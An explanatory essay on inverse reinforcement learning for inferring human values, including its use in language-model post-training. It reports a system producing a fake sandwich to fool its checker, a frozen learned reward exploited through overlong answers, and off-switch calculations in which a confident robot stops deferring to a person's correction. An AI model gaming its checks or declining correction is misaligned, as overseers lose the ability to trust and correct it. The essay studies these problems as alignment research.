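Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, doubt that IRL can scale safely to very capable systems. IRL assumes that people optimise a reward, but they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Immorality is a separate problem from the other three, because a learner could recover exactly what a cruel person wants and it would still be wrong to pursue it.

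Taylor and colleagues also find it hard to see how we could be confident that a system has learned our goals rather than similar ones that differ in some case nobody has discovered. They retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead.

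Undiscovered cases matter less when the reward is for a single task. We can test a robot that puts plates in a rack on the plates and racks it will use, and retrain it if it breaks one. But a system that acts on human values has to judge situations that no one has demonstrated. Suppose an assistant has learned that the person at the stream values a clean jump at 3, a soaking at −1 and the bridge at 0, and it can now drain the stream. Draining produces neither a clean jump nor a soaking, so the learned reward rates it the same as walking to the bridge. If the assistant also gives a little weight to saving time, it will drain the stream. The person has never had to choose whether there should be a stream, so the record contains no evidence of whether they want one.

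### What the methods would need

Relative entropy IRL and guided cost learning have to try actions out. When Finn and colleagues' robot did this, it risked at most a broken plate. In medicine, the trials would have to include treatments that doctors avoid. Learning why doctors never combine two drugs, for example, would require data on what happens to patients who take both. Each trial of a pension system would require a whole country and take several decades to produce a result.

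A simulator would avoid the harm, but any errors in it would cause errors in the inferred reward. Existing records are safe to use, but they seldom show the actions people avoid. When the goal is to learn human values, those actions include most of what we would want the system to avoid.

The features also have to include the things people care about, and nobody has a complete list of those things. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell says that if a system starts by assuming a person cares about only a few things, it becomes too sure of its estimates and disobeys the person more often than it should.

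We also can't check the result by seeing whether the system behaves like a person. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network that best predicted optimal demonstrators had inferred useless rewards. A system could pass every imitation test on familiar cases and still be wrong about the stream.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

People can tell a system what they want without demonstrating it. Some ways of doing this avoid the problem of unknown dynamics, but others only replace it with the problem of not knowing what consequences people expect.

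Comparisons between outcomes come closest to avoiding it. Suppose we ask the person at the stream to choose between having landed cleanly and having crossed by the bridge. Under the usual noisy choice rule, they choose the clean landing with probability e^r/(e^r + 1). If they choose it 95% of the time, r is about 3, and the calculation doesn't use p. Asking them to compare a soaking with the bridge gives the other reward in the same way.

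This works only if the comparison is between outcomes. If we ask whether the person would rather jump or walk, they will answer using their own estimate of p, so we still can't separate their preferences from their beliefs. Most comparisons that matter have this problem. Someone who prefers one hospital budget to another, for example, is comparing what they expect the budgets to do. People can also be wrong about an outcome they are looking at. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to put food in a room and instead produces a fake sandwich that fools both the camera and the person checking.

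People stop a robot when they expect its action to turn out badly, so corrections depend heavily on what they believe. Suppose a robot is about to jump over the stream carrying someone who thinks the jump has a 10% chance of success, when the true chance is 90%. If a clean landing is worth r = 3 to them and a failed jump is worth −1, they value the jump at 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and stop the robot. A robot that assumes they know the true chance will infer that 0.9r − 0.1 is negative, so r is below about 0.11. It should still stop, but it shouldn't conclude that the person hardly cares about landing cleanly.

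A system can ask people about situations that no one has demonstrated, such as whether to drain the stream. Honest answers can also help it separate a person's beliefs from the reward. The difficulty is knowing when to ask. Taylor and colleagues describe KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and asks a person whenever the hypotheses give different predictions. At the stream with p = 0.5, rewards of 5 for a clean jump and −1 for a soaking fit the choices just as well as rewards of 2 for both. If p falls to 0.1, one pair of rewards favours the bridge and the other favours jumping, so the system asks. Under certain conditions, it asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. But one of its hypotheses has to be correct, and researchers know efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses.

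Text covers far more situations than anyone could demonstrate, and it often includes people's reasons. It also describes what actions led to, so a system can learn something about the dynamics without trying the actions itself. But it learns what the writers claimed, and some of them were mistaken or lying. Hadfield-Menell mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets and that users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised.

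### Language models, where the dynamics are known

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is known and deterministic. If the text is "the colour of the sky is" and the model adds "blue", the next state can only be "the colour of the sky is blue".

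Much of the difficulty in earlier sections therefore disappears. The learner needs no model of the dynamics, and the maximum entropy model can't favor actions that rely on good luck, because chance plays no part in their outcomes. The learner can also generate trial runs on a computer without harming anyone. The partition function still has far too many terms to calculate, since 100,000 possible tokens allow 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. But the learner can estimate the gradient by comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers, as guided cost learning does.

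Models usually learn from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrated answers more probable. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a special case of IRL. The implied reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability, which equals the reward behind the demonstrations up to potential shaping. When we swapped two destinations earlier, a reward of this kind could only repeat the old policy. This problem doesn't arise for text, because appending a token always has the same effect.

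But such a reward contains only what is already in the model, and maximising it favours short answers because every extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning, which rewards tokens that later training made more likely. They report that further training with this reward consistently improved on supervised fine-tuning.

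*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes IRL as fine-tuning with the added constraint that the model must be optimal under some reward. If the reward can be any function, this constraint excludes nothing, because we can always build a suitable reward from the model's log-probabilities. Any improvement has to come from restricting the reward or from training the model on its own answers. The survey gives a reason to expect training on its own answers to help. The bound on the loss from copying demonstrations grows with the square of the answer's length, so it is 100 times larger for an answer ten times as long.

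### How well does it work?

Several recent methods adapt adversarial imitation to language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a single model both to answer questions and to act as a critic. The critic is given an expert's answer and the model's, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer and a smaller reward for a tie. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much simpler reward based on eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

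Both groups compared their methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference-based training method. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | IRL | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: arithmetic puzzles, correct | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
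| Cai and colleagues: general mathematics, correct | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Cai and colleagues: poems preferred to an expert's | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |
| Wiliński and colleagues: answers preferred to the original model's | 79.0% | 82.0% | 85.8% | – |

IRL did better than fine-tuning and DPO in every row, and on the arithmetic puzzles it nearly matched a method that could check its answers. In the last row, DPO and IRL both started from the fine-tuned model, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. When Wiliński and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, IRL scored only 72.1%. With a different base model, IRL after fine-tuning scored 61.8%, while training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings scored 75.9%.

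Both groups made DPO's preference pairs by treating the demonstrated answer as preferred to the model's own, without collecting any human comparisons. All three methods therefore learned from the same demonstrations, and the table doesn't show that demonstrations are better evidence than human preferences. Sun and van der Schaar describe training on real human comparisons as a form of IRL too, and note that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

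Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward for the individual steps of an argument. One model scored 85.8% on school mathematics problems with their method and 70.1% with fine-tuning. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, but only if we take the best of three versions of the reward in each case. The version that scored every token got 38.4% on those mathematics problems. The method also relies on a check that a learner of human values wouldn't have. It counts a model's reasoning as good if the final answer matches the expert's, which in mathematics is almost the same as checking that the answer is correct.

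These results show that IRL can get more out of demonstrations than copying does. They provide little evidence about human values, because other language models wrote many of the demonstrations and judged many of the results. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results.

Wiliński and colleagues also found that a learned reward failed once they stopped updating it, much as the robot's learned cost did in the almond example. When they froze the reward and kept training the fine-tuned model on it, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Longer answers had been a sign of a good demonstration, so the reward favoured length, and further training on it made the answers much too long. They then beat the original model's answers only 58.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% when the researchers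 kept updating the reward. The researchers could diagnose the fault because the reward had only eight named features. When they removed length from those features, the frozen reward worked almost as well as the updated one, at 83.7% against 84.6%. A reward for human values would have many more features, and some of its faults might not show up in anything we can count.

### Readers and tools

The dynamics are known only while the model is writing. In a conversation, the next state also includes the user's reply, which the model can't calculate. If the model can use tools, the next state may depend on whether a program crashes or how someone reacts to an email. These transitions are uncertain, and some are expensive or harmful to try.

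Suppose a chatbot advises people whether to jump over streams. A person rating its answers has r = 3 and assumes that jumps succeed 75% of the time, so they value the advice "jump" at 2. A learner that sees only the text and the rating will assign that text a reward of 2. For a user whose stream has flooded, so that p is 0.1, following the advice is worth −0.6. The learner still assigns the text a reward of 2, because that reward depends on the rater's belief about streams.

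A longer prompt that describes the stream would help the rater judge the advice for that particular stream, but the rater would still be predicting what happens after the user reads the advice. To learn a reward for the effects of advice, the system needs evidence about those effects, which it can get only by tracking what users do or by relying on someone's predictions.

### Acting without knowing the reward

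Behaviour alone probably can't reveal human values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we also need assumptions about how people plan, and even with the right assumptions, many reward functions fit the same choices. Those reward functions may differ in exactly the undiscovered cases that worry Taylor and colleagues.

But a system may not need to identify a single reward. Brown (2025) argues in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* that a system should track the remaining uncertainty, choose actions that do reasonably well under all plausible rewards, and ask for more information when no such action exists. Suppose we know only that r lies between 2 and 5. If p is above 1/3, jumping is better than the bridge for every possible r. If p is below 1/6, the bridge is always better. The choice depends on the exact value of r only when p is between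 1/6 and 1/3, and the system can then ask for more information or take the bridge.

Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell explains that a robot will always let a person switch it off if it is unsure of its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot considers its plan equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 2 if they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

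The robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision 40% of the time, deferring to them is worth only 0.8, and the robot does better by going ahead. The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it is 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 3.7, while deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 3.41. Hadfield-Menell says we should expect any system to defer less as it grows confident about what people want, if it regards them as somewhat irrational.

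That confidence may be misplaced if the true reward is not among the candidates the system considers. If the person avoids jumping in spring because it frightens the ducks, and none of the candidate rewards includes ducks, every candidate may favor jumping. The system then has no reason to ask the person, because the candidates agree. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues try to address such cases with inverse reward design, which treats a reward as reliable only for the kinds of environment its designer had in mind. A robot whose designer thought about grass, gravel and gold becomes uncertain when it meets another kind of terrain, but it must still detect that the terrain is new.

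Since we probably can't list everything we care about, Hadfield-Menell thinks systems should defer to people more than the systems' own estimates would justify. He accepts that this makes them less useful. His example of a system that deferred too much is Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept asking whether people wanted help. He expects the market to push developers towards systems that ask less.
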